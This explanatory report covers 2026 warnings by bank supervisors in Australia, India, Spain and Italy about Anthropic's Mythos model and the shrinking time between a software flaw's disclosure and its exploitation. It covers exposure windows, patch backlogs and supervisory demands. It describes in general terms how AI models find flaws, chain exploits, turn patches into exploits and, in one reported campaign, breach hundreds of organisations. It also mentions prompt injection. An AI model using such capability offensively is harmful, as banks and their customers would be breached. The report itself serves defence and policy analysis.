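# Bank supervisors' 2026 warnings about Anthropic's Mythos and the shrinking time between a software flaw and an attack

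## Mythos, the four authorities and the basic terms

A bank has to repair flaws in the software it uses before someone exploits them to break in. AI models that can find such flaws and write the code to attack them may leave banks less time to make repairs.

In April and May 2026, bank supervisors in Australia, India, Spain and Italy each warned about the shrinking time between a software flaw and an attack. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees the safety of banks, and in three of these countries the central bank does all or part of that job. The warnings were prompted by Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), a model that the American AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations.

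### A flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a bank runs its website on a server program from an outside software maker. When a customer logs in, the program sets aside memory for a user name of 200 characters but never checks the length, so a longer name spills into the memory next to it. A weakness like this in software or hardware, which an attacker could use, is called a *vulnerability*, or flaw. It can sit in the code for twenty years without doing harm because no customer has a user name that long.

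An *exploit* is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it would be a very long user name, written so that the part that spills over becomes an instruction the server carries out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different jobs, and that an attacker needs to do both. Many flaws never yield a useful exploit. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that decodes video, but Anthropic's technical report on the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), judged that turning it into a working exploit would be hard.

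An attacker often needs more than one exploit. The long user name might give him control of only the web program. To reach customer accounts, he would need another exploit, against the operating system, to gain an administrator's rights, and perhaps a third to get the data out. A sequence of exploits that achieves more than any one of them could alone is called an *exploit chain*. Banco de España's text on Mythos, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), explains the term with the same steps of entry, wider privileges and theft of data. A bank cannot safely ignore a flaw that looks minor by itself, because an attacker may be able to use it in a chain.

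In the example, a security researcher finds the flaw on 1 March and tells the maker the same day. Until then the flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker and has no patch. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with it. On 20 March the maker publishes a *patch*, a software change that removes a vulnerability. This one is a few lines of code that reject any name over 200 characters.

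When the flaw is published, it also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue by year and serial number. The maker, the bank and the bank's other suppliers can then be sure they mean the same flaw. The flaw also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, the score is higher if an attacker can use the flaw with little effort and no prior access, and if the harm would be grave, such as remote control of the whole machine. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The invented flaw would score about 9.8, since anyone on the internet can type a user name. By the bulletin's count, about ten critical CVEs a day appeared across all software in 2022–25, so a bank first has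 to work out which of them affect programs it runs. The score also doesn't account for what attackers are doing, so a 9.8 for which nobody has an exploit may be less urgent than a 7 that criminals already use.

The bank learns of the patch on 20 March. It tests the patch on a copy of the website, waits for a quiet weekend and installs it on 19 April. Meanwhile, an attacker compares the old program with the new one to see what the maker changed, and finishes an exploit on 25 March. The first known attack, on another company, comes on 27 March. Security people call a flaw at this stage an N-day, which Carlini and colleagues describe as known but not yet widely patched.

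Three intervals follow from these dates:

- *Time to exploit* runs from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack. Here it is 7 days. Had an attacker found the flaw alone and used it on 20 February, it would be minus 28 days.
- *Remediation time* runs from learning of a vulnerability to having it patched or otherwise closed on the systems affected. For this bank it is 30 days. A firewall rule that blocks very long user names could have closed the flaw sooner.
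- The *exposure window* is the period in which a working exploit exists and the system is still unrepaired. It lasts from 25 March to 19 April, or 25 days.

If an AI model writes the exploit within hours of the patch, the exposure window grows from 25 days to 30, even though the bank patches as fast as before.

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Carlini and colleagues, this skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unaided, rather than from specific training. This matters to supervisors because every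 leading AI company is trying to improve the same things. Aldasoro and colleagues note that within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was scoring at a similar level on British government tests.

Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, attributes this largely to the model's cyber skills, which can serve attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision did not stem from requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for managing the risks of powerful models.

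Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before new code ships. In the short run, attackers could gain more if AI companies release the models carelessly. A limited release would let defenders start on the most important systems before models of similar ability became widely available. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers were less alarmed by the model's skill at finding flaws than by its ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for exploits and combine those blocks into complete attack chains.

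Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and the Banco de España text acknowledges that commercial positioning may have played a part. Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try first on a less risky model. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

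Anthropic made the limited release through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives vetted organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws. *Defensive access* is this kind of permission to use a restricted model on one's own systems. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June notice that brought in about 150 more organisations, puts the original group at roughly 50.

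The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, such as searching their code for flaws and staging trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. When the project began, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found, according to Carlini and colleagues.

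All eleven named partners are American, and only one, JPMorganChase, is a bank. Banco de España describes the whole group as US firms. Supervisors in Sydney, Mumbai, Madrid and Rome therefore had reason to think their banks would learn of the flaws second-hand, when a patch arrived.

### The four authorities

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation funds, which manage Australians' retirement savings. It is separate from the country's central bank. APRA licenses banks, writes binding prudential standards and can give directions to firms that fall short. In a letter to every firm it regulates, APRA (2026) threatened "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. APRA's accompanying media release proposed no additional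 requirements at that stage, so the threat was based on existing rules.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), writes the rules for banks and supervises them. It licenses and inspects banks, issues binding directions and can fine banks that disobey. In *Winning in the AI Era*, the governor, Malhotra (2026), listed new capital rules and stronger supervision of technology risk as parts of one programme. The RBI's warning was an advisory from its Department of Supervision on "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards" (AI-ACT&RS). KPMG, a consulting firm, summarises it in *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026). KPMG says the advisory is addressed to all commercial banks, from the large state-owned ones to small finance banks and payments banks, and presents its clauses, including faster patching, as RBI requirements. A second advisory, for payment operators that are not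 banks, followed on 1 June.

Spain and Italy belong to the euro area, where the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt directly supervises the largest banks, broadly those with more than €30 billion in assets. These include Santander and BBVA in Spain, and Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit in Italy. National authorities supervise the smaller banks and lend staff to the teams that examine the large ones. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on one unnamed source, says ECB supervisors were preparing in mid-April to ask banks how ready they were for Mythos, through their regular contacts and without a special meeting of top managers.

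The Bank of Spain (Banco de España) supervises the country's smaller banks within this system. As a central bank, it also monitors the stability of the whole financial system and publishes a Financial Stability Report twice a year. Its text on Mythos is a box in the spring 2026 edition. Such boxes contain analysis and recommendations that banks are not required to follow.

The Bank of Italy (Banca d'Italia) has the same double role, and it uses its powers over small banks. Governor Fabio Panetta, in Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), the speech that accompanies its annual report, credits its interventions with containing trouble at some small banks in recent months and notes that the most fragile firms have left the market. In the same speech, he publicly set out expectations for banks on AI and cyber risk but did not order them to act. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational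 Resilience Act, supports both central banks' statements. Since January 2025, it has set common rules for how financial firms manage, test and outsource their technology.

### The order of events

Officials elsewhere acted first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting on 7 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The following week, Mythos dominated the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank meetings in Washington, where Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called it a very serious challenge, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The four authorities followed over the next six weeks.

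| Date in 2026 | Authority | Form of the warning | Names Mythos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Reserve Bank of India | Advisory to commercial banks | Not in KPMG's summary |
| 30 April | APRA | Letter to all regulated firms | Yes |
| 14 May | Bank of Spain | Box in the Financial Stability Report | Yes |
| 29 May | Bank of Italy | Governor's annual speech | No |

Two of the four dates fall in April, so "May 2026" is only a rough label for the warnings.

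The link to Mythos is firmer for some authorities than for others. In India it rests on timing and on what officials said around the advisory. Rediff's *Banks On Alert Over AI Security Risks* (2026) reported on 23 April, four days before the advisory, that the finance minister had met the heads of banks over the risks from Mythos. The Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI* mentioned the advisories alongside a June statement by an RBI deputy governor, Swaminathan J, that the central bank was prepared for AI-related threats. Panetta referred only to recent news of "advanced AI models" that detect vulnerabilities with unprecedented speed and depth. Reuters's *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks* (Za, 2026) connected his remarks to Mythos and named Anthropic among the companies the Bank of Italy was in contact with.

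## What the supervisors in Australia, India, Spain and Italy said

APRA examined firms before writing to them. The RBI issued instructions, Banco de España published an analysis, and Panetta spent two pages of a speech about the Italian economy on the subject. The four supervisors therefore relied on different kinds of evidence and asked banks for different things.

### Australia: slow patching, found before Mythos

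In late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos, APRA looked at how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees were using AI. It published its findings in the letter of 30 April 2026. Most of the letter concerns the firms' own AI projects, for tasks such as writing software, sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. Only one paragraph mentions Mythos, as an example of the powerful new models that could increase cyber threats.

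In an attachment for executives, APRA writes that firms' timelines for security fixes, such as patches and configuration changes, are "not consistently aligned to the accelerated threat environment". Some firms had not shortened their repair times to match the shorter time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Wide differences in technology between organisations and a growing number of flaws needing urgent repair made this worse. Some firms had started using AI to look for flaws in their own systems and now struggled to fix them as fast as they found them.

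APRA's phrase "not consistently" is mild and hard to check, since it could mean that one firm in ten lagged or nine in ten. APRA does not say how many firms it examined, how many days they took to install a patch, or how many days it would accept. It also selected large firms, so the review offers little evidence about small mutual banks. APRA had the evidence of slow patching before it had heard of Mythos, so the finding does not depend on Anthropic's announcement of the model.

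The attachment also lists weaknesses that affect how many flaws a firm creates and how far an intruder can get. Programmers who use AI produce code faster, which strains the controls that test and approve changes before release. Patches usually have to pass through the same controls. Firms had not yet adapted their access systems to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves and need log-in rights. Some employees used AI tools outside the approved channels, often with only a written policy to stop them. APRA also lists newer forms of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

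APRA expects firms to patch in good time, keep tight control of administrator accounts, automate the search for vulnerabilities and test AI-generated code. If AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a way to keep that operation running without it. Directors have to understand AI well enough to challenge their managers; APRA had found boards relying too much on vendors' presentations. APRA refers firms to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security, for advice on threats from frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

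APRA's media release of the same day is firmer than the letter. The letter mentions a "potential for increased cyber threats" from models such as Mythos, while in the release APRA expects such models to make attacks more likely, faster and larger. Therese McCarthy Hockey, the APRA member who signed the letter, adds in the release that firms need to find and patch vulnerabilities much faster. APRA's threat of enforcement covers failures to manage AI risks in general and is not tied to any particular patching time.

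### India: the advisory and the statements around it

The Indian warning is harder to identify, because several official and unofficial statements appeared within a week and news reports tend to treat them as one.

The earliest of these came on 22 April, when Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators, banks to review* cited three unnamed people familiar with the RBI's thinking. They said the RBI's preliminary assessment was that Mythos could speed up both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws. One said RBI officials had discussed the model over the previous fortnight with the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England in particular. Two also said guidelines were being prepared for banks that sign up with AI companies. The RBI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the report relies on insiders' accounts of its thinking. The RBI wrote to banks five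 days later.

The Indian government was more open. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman told bankers at their April meeting that the threat from "the latest AI Model" was unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). On 26 April CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued a high-severity advisory warning that frontier models could find vulnerabilities, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The RBI issued its advisory to commercial banks the next day.

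KPMG sets out that advisory clause by clause. The advisory covers both attackers who use AI (clause 4, with six sub-clauses) and the AI that banks use themselves (clause 5, with thirteen). Patching comes under clause 4.3, which has four main parts.

First, banks have to assess and patch vulnerabilities faster on systems that are critical or exposed to attack. KPMG's summary doesn't give a time limit in days.

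Banks also need an up-to-date inventory of their hardware and software, because they won't know to patch a machine that is missing from it. Suppose the bank in the earlier example ran its server program on forty machines but listed only thirty-five. It could patch those thirty-five on 19 April, report the job as done, and leave the other five open to attack.

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a program. Software makers build programs largely from ready-made parts, many of them open-source, and the buyer often cannot tell which ones. When a researcher finds a flaw in a library such as FFmpeg, a bank that holds these lists can search them for the library's name the same day. A bank without them has to ask each supplier and wait for an answer, which adds to its remediation time. The same clause asks for controls over open-source and third-party components.

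Finally, banks have to record, approve and track every exception. For example, a bank may delay a patch because it would break an old payment program. The exposure window stays open, but a named person has accepted the risk and someone has to revisit the decision.

The rest of clause 4 is about limiting the damage when a flaw is fixed too late. Banks should design their systems assuming an intruder is already inside, watch for AI-assisted attacks, rehearse their response and prepare staff for faked voices and videos. They may use AI tools for security work, but only under approved arrangements that keep sensitive data from leaking.

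KPMG's slides end with the services the firm can sell to banks, and their wording may be stronger or weaker than the RBI's. They include no evidence for the advisory, such as inspection results, incidents or measured patching times.

*Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of the Reserve Bank of India's annual report of 29 May, lists one study on vulnerability management and another on whether firms had enough IT and security staff among the studies the RBI completed in the year to March. So the RBI, like APRA, was looking at how firms deal with flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos, though it gives no results from either study. The chapter's sections on supervision mention neither Mythos nor the AI advisory, even though the chapter includes rules on loan losses and bank capital that the RBI issued on 27 April, the same day as the advisory. For the year ahead,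 the RBI plans to review the cyber risks that come from firms' own use of AI tools, rather than from outsiders using AI to attack them.

As far as the record shows, the RBI first publicly linked its advisories to Mythos at a press conference on 5 June. In the transcript (Reserve Bank of India, 2026), a reporter asks whether any Indian bank has access to the model, and Malhotra replies that, to the best of his knowledge, none has. Swaminathan, who is responsible for cyber security, then says that the RBI has issued "the required advisories" to prepare the firms it regulates and that it remains fully prepared for such threats.

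This supports only a loose link between the advisory and Mythos. Swaminathan was answering a question about Mythos more than five weeks after the first advisory, and he did not say that the model had prompted it. He also gave his assurance before the deadline for banks to assess their gaps. They had until the end of June to complete a board-approved assessment, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Moves to Shield Banks From Emerging AI Threats*, which relays a Business Standard report.

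Outlook Business' *AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Emerge as Most Important Near-Term Challenge* reports that an RBI survey found Indian institutions had robust practices in testing critical systems for vulnerabilities, but weaker ones in staff awareness and training. The testing result doesn't show how quickly institutions patch, because a bank can be good at finding its flaws and slow to repair them, the problem APRA described in Australia. On 31 July the RBI went beyond advisories and issued formal directions to commercial banks, titled *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026).

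### Spain: doubts about the model, concern about the trend

Banco de España analysed Mythos at greater length than the other three supervisors and was the most sceptical of the claims about it. In Box 5.3, it attributes those claims to Anthropic, using words such as "reportedly", and then gives reasons for caution.

The main one concerns sources. The bank writes that all the available information came from Anthropic's own announcements and that nobody had yet fully and independently validated the model's abilities. Anthropic's possible commercial motive is another reason to look for outside evidence, though it doesn't make the claims false. The statement about sources may also have been a little out of date when the box appeared on 14 May. The box does not mention the British government tests on which, according to the Bank for International Settlements bulletin, GPT-5.5 reached a level similar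 to Mythos within weeks.

The bank tells readers to avoid alarmist interpretations and finds "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" from models such as Mythos. A systemic threat is one to the financial system as a whole. In the bank's view, attackers would have to hit several banks, or a provider that many of them use, severely and for a long time to pose such a threat. A single bank could therefore suffer a very damaging attack that isn't systemic. The finding also covers only immediate threats, and the bank is much more concerned about the next few years.

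In the same box, the bank compares AI with quantum computing, which may one day break much of the encryption that protects payments. It rates the probability that the quantum risk materialises as medium to low, over the medium to long term. It rates the probability for AI as high, within one to three years, because the tools are cheap to adopt and run on existing infrastructure. The bank has doubts about Anthropic's claims for Mythos, but argues that even if the model is no better than its rivals, it is one more step in a steady improvement of the tools available to attackers.

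According to the bank, Mythos's new ability was to find vulnerabilities automatically and then combine them into exploit chains. This cuts the time between identifying a flaw and using it in an attack. The bank says European rules such as DORA already contain the right controls but were written with slower and less automated attackers in mind. It would therefore keep the rules and update the assumptions and scenarios that banks and supervisors use with them.

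One example is *threat-led penetration testing*, in which a hired team attacks a lender's live systems using the methods of real criminals. The bank wants these teams to be able to imitate the most sophisticated attacks, including those that use models such as Mythos. A team without such a model would be testing the lender's defences against outdated methods.

The recommendations call for banks to test software more rigorously with the provider before it goes live, so that fewer exploitable flaws get through. Banks should fix flaws faster, get better at detecting intruders and make decisions more quickly. They should also split their networks into segments, to stop an attacker who has taken over the web server from reaching customer accounts. Banco de España asks for faster repairs but cautions that rushed fixes may be of uncertain quality. The other three warnings do not mention this risk.

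The bank also looks at how little AI companies disclose. It cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT score developers on what they publish about their models. The average score was 41%, 17 points lower than in 2024. Disclosure matters to the bank's complaint about validation because a supervisor in Madrid without access to Mythos can judge it only from what Anthropic and a few outside testers choose to publish. This is partly why the bank asks that firms outside the United States have access to Project Glasswing or something like it.

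### Italy: a short passage with no model named

Banca d'Italia's warning takes up a few paragraphs near the end of Panetta's speech. Elsewhere in the speech, Panetta is mostly positive about AI. He wants Italian firms to adopt it faster and thinks it could add between 0.2 and more than 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth.

The best evidence in the passage is that incidents at Italian banks had risen sharply and that the central bank's supervisors had found shortcomings in how banks manage these risks. Neither point is about new models. Panetta relies on the news for his claim that new models find flaws with "unprecedented speed and depth", and he does not refer to any test by Banca d'Italia or anyone else.

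He adds that this ability can help banks patch more quickly, but that criminals can also exploit it, especially where a bank's safeguards are inadequate. Much of the risk is therefore within the bank's own control.

Panetta wants the people who run banks to set up sound controls, make clear who is responsible for what, and prepare plans for acting in time. Banks remain responsible for their systems when an outside provider runs them. He also wants banks to spend more on infrastructure and skilled staff while profits are high. He does not ask for a particular patching time, or for faster patching as such.

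That last argument is weakest for Italy's small banks, where it matters most. According to the same speech, the largest Italian banking groups spend about as much on technology as their main European peers, but small banks, with some exceptions, lag behind. The smaller banks are also less profitable, so they have less money to catch up.

The timing supports Reuters' link between this passage and Mythos, since the "recent weeks" before 29 May include most of the coverage of Anthropic's announcement. But Panetta used the plural, and GPT-5.5 had come out in the same period, so he seems to have been warning about a group of models, of which Mythos was the best known.

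Retellings of these warnings can also change what the models are supposed to be good at. Panetta's word was "depth", which suggests flaws that earlier searches had not reached. APRA, Banco de España and Panetta do not credit the models with accuracy in finding flaws, which would mean that most of the flaws they report turn out to be real. The word "accuracy" does not appear in KPMG's summary of the Indian advisory or in Reuters' April report from Mumbai either, so an account in which the supervisors warn of "speed and accuracy" has added the second word. The difference matters because a model that finds deep flaws along with hundreds of false ones would leave a bank's security staff with many reports to sort through.

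### The four warnings compared

| Authority | Names Mythos? | Main weakness | Demand on banks | View on access to restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA | Yes, as an example | Patching timelines that do not consistently match faster attacks; weak oversight of firms' own AI | Timely patching, automated search for flaws, boards that understand AI | None stated |
| Reserve Bank of India | Not in KPMG's summary of the advisory; officials answered a question about it in June | Long exposure to known flaws; software components that banks cannot see | Faster patching of critical and exposed systems, inventories, component lists, tracked exceptions | Hoped for access in June and awaited details |
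| Banco de España | Yes, at length | Defences and rules designed for slower attackers; technology that many firms share | Shorter remediation times, better detection, more testing before release | Firms outside the United States need it |
| Banca d'Italia | No | Shortcomings in managing IT and cyber risk | Clear responsibilities, plans for timely action, more investment | Plans to use new models once they are public |

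The warnings differ more than the table suggests. APRA and the RBI have direct authority over the firms they wrote to, and their explicit demands include patching. Banco de España recommends shorter remediation times in a non-binding report, and Panetta leaves the subject to banks' own plans. None of the four gives a target in days, so banks still have to decide for themselves how much faster to repair flaws.

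The number of warnings, four in five weeks, also adds little to the case that attackers were already moving faster, because the warnings are not independent measurements of the same problem. Only APRA reports a finding about the speed of repair, and it gives no figures. Banco de España bases its reasoning on what Anthropic had published, and Panetta bases his on the news. The warnings do show that four authorities with different powers and information found the risk plausible enough to raise in public.

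None of the supervisors tells banks to avoid AI. APRA writes that firms that don't embrace it may put themselves at a strategic disadvantage, and suggests AI as one way to find and fix vulnerabilities. Banco de España would use it to catch flaws while software is still being designed. The RBI is the most cautious, at least in KPMG's account, because it insists on approved tools and protected data.

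### Why one model stood for a whole class

All four warnings apply to any AI model that can find and exploit flaws, although the public discussion was about Mythos. APRA refers to frontier models "such as" Mythos and describes its rules as neutral between technologies and vendors. Banco de España describes Mythos as part of a broader trend. Panetta refers to models in the plural, and the Indian clauses that KPMG summarises refer to AI-accelerated threats in general.

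The supervisors responded when they did partly because Anthropic had given them something definite to respond to. AI had been getting better at programming for years, but the improvement was gradual, so there was no particular date on which supervisors had to respond. On 7 April they had a named product, a technical report full of examples, and a developer that considered the product too risky to put on general sale. Bank chiefs and ministers were soon asking about it. Supervisors who had long complained about slow patching could now point to Mythos as a reason to treat the problem as urgent.

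The restricted release of Mythos raised a question about access that the wider trend did not. A bank in Mumbai or Madrid could ask why JPMorganChase had the model and it did not. The reporter at the June press conference asked whether any Indian bank had access yet, and Banco de España names Project Glasswing when it asks for firms outside the United States to be let in.

Journalists made the remaining connections to Mythos. Zee Business put the name in the headline of its report on CERT-In's advisory about frontier models. Outlook Business mentioned it in an article on the RBI's survey, though the RBI remarks it quoted were about AI-enabled attacks. Reuters also mentioned it in its report on Panetta's speech. A familiar name helps readers see what an official is probably talking about, but several such articles make it look as if every authority had issued a warning about one product.

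There is also a case for singling out Mythos because of its abilities. If Anthropic's account is right, the model could find unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack without much human help, which had previously taken a skilled team. Banco de España identifies this combination as what was new. But if GPT-5.5 was scoring at a similar level within weeks, Mythos's lead was short. A bank that prepared only for Mythos would have prepared for the one model whose developer was deciding who could use it.

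Which AI model is involved hardly matters for repair. The bank in the earlier example, which took 30 days to install a patch, would be safer if it took five days, whichever model the attacker used, if any. The model does matter a good deal for access, because in April 2026 a bank had to be on Anthropic's list to search its own systems with Mythos.

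## How the time between a flaw and an attack gets shorter

The flaw in the bank's website passed through six steps: discovery, disclosure, patch, working exploit, attack and repair. The order can change, since a zero-day exploit comes before the patch and a fast bank may finish its repair before anyone attacks. The supervisors worried that AI would make the exploit and the attack come sooner while the repair took as long as before.

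### Which steps AI can speed up

| Interval | What AI can do for an attacker | What AI can do for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discovery | Search more code at lower cost | Run the same search, often with better access to the code |
| Discovery to patch | Little, unless word of the flaw gets out | Draft and test a fix |
| Patch to working exploit | Work out what the patch changed and write an exploit | Show which flaws are usable in practice, so that those come first |
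| Exploit to attack | Reach many targets at once | Spot intruders sooner |
| Patch to repair | Nothing | Find the affected machines and help with testing |

AI saves the most time on reading and writing code, which is most of what attackers do between the release of a patch and a working exploit. A bank fixing the flaw also has to get approvals, do trial runs and wait for a quiet weekend, and faster coding does not shorten that wait. Aldasoro and colleagues add that defenders have more to do, because they must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Attackers may therefore gain even if both sides adopt the same tools at the same pace.

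*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay on the site of the venture capital firm a16z, uses data from the security company GreyNoise to describe an attack that shows which steps between a flaw and an attack had already become faster. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and made their first break-in less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download, so restricting access to Mythos would not have stopped him.

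If nobody had used the two flaws earlier, the time to exploit was about four days, and most of that passed before the attacker began. A better model could have saved him a few hours at most. AI did more to increase the number of victims one person could reach in a morning.

### Unknown flaws and published flaws

If a flaw is unknown, an attacker can exploit it before the bank has a patch to install, and the bank can only limit the damage. To prevent this, a defender has to find the flaw first, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. Attackers have begun to use AI too. In 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it.

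The race to exploit or patch a published flaw starts at disclosure, when everyone learns of it at once. Google's researchers think attackers now gain most from AI at this stage. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, they attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 to the fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than search for new flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework built to analyse security patches and generate exploits.

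Some flaws fall between the two groups. Open-source projects often keep a flaw under embargo, which means the few people who know about it stay quiet while they prepare the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found such a flaw well before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, attackers can start work before disclosure. Ezra and Zhang describe a similar case from October 2026, when two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP leaked early. Exploit attempts reached the decoy servers Amazon runs to catch attackers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

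### The exposure window

Two dates determine how long a bank is exposed. Let *E* be the day on which a working exploit first exists and *R* the day on which the bank completes its repair, both counted from disclosure. Then:

exposure window = max(0, *R* − *E*)

The window is zero if the repair comes first. In this illustrative example, the bank always completes its repair on day 30.

| Exploit exists from | Repair complete | Exposure window |
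|---|---|---|
| Day 32 | Day 30 | 0 days |
| Day 5 | Day 30 | 25 days |
| Day 0.5 | Day 30 | 29.5 days |

The bank repairs the flaw on day 30 in all three cases. It goes from safe to exposed for 25 days only because the exploit arrives earlier. An exploit that arrives ten times sooner, on day 0.5 instead of day 5, adds only 4.5 days of exposure. If the bank then moves its repair from day 30 to day 5, the window shrinks from 29.5 days to 4.5. Once exploits appear within hours, the length of the window depends almost entirely on how fast the bank repairs the flaw.

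Zero-days are the exception. If an attacker has an exploit 28 days before disclosure and the flaw is repaired 30 days after disclosure, *E* is −28 and the window is 58 days. A faster repair can remove at most the 30 days after disclosure.

The formula gives the number of days a bank is exposed but doesn't measure how likely an attack is on any of them. A bank can be exposed for 25 days without being attacked, or lose its data on the first day. Banks also rarely know *E*. Published statistics use the date of the first known attack, which comes later than the exploit. In the earlier example of the bank's website, the exploit existed on day 5 and the first known attack came on day 7, so calculating from the attack date would give 23 days instead of 25.

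### When findings outrun repairs

Defenders who use AI to search for flaws will find more of them to fix. Suppose a bank gets 100 serious findings a month and can fix 80. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 120 after six months. If a better search tool doubles the findings to 200 and the bank can still fix only 80, the backlog grows by 120 a month and reaches 720 after six months, which is six times as large.

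A backlog also delays repairs of new findings. If the bank works through its list in order, a finding that arrives behind 120 others waits six weeks, and one behind 720 others waits nine months. Even if the bank also doubled its repair staff and made 160 fixes a month, 200 findings a month would leave a backlog of 240 after six months, twice the original figure.

A longer list of known flaws does not necessarily put a bank in greater danger, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. A bank is no worse off for finding a flaw in its own code that nobody else knows about. Faster discovery does harm when the findings are public, because attackers learn of each flaw while the bank is too busy to fix it quickly. It also does harm when a dangerous flaw waits for repair behind hundreds of minor ones. A bank can reduce both problems by fixing the most urgent flaws first instead of in order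 of arrival, provided it can tell which ones are urgent.

More flaws are being made public. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven critical CVEs a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only about seven weeks, because they downloaded the data on 18 May. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. This is good for Firefox users, because each fix closes a flaw that someone else might have found.

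The same economists think the jump in spring 2026 may be related to Mythos and other coding models, and the smaller jump around 2021 to the first AI coding assistants. But they note that the counts also depend on how much software the world uses and how many researchers are looking for flaws. They leave open whether the fixes will continue at the higher rate or fall once the easier bugs are gone.

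Google's later figures, which include flaws of every severity, show no decline in disclosures by the end of the summer. Greig reports 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. No bank runs all of the affected software, but each has to check which flaws are in the software it uses.

There are signs of the backlog effect outside banking. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier and took 43 days to fix one fully, up from 32. It also names two flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they received more reports than they could handle, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and one at the bounty platform HackerOne.

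### What the measurements show

The figures people usually quote for the speed of attacks come from three organisations. Each measures something different, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant report a *mean* time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, says an earlier edition of their report gave five days for 2023, down from 32.

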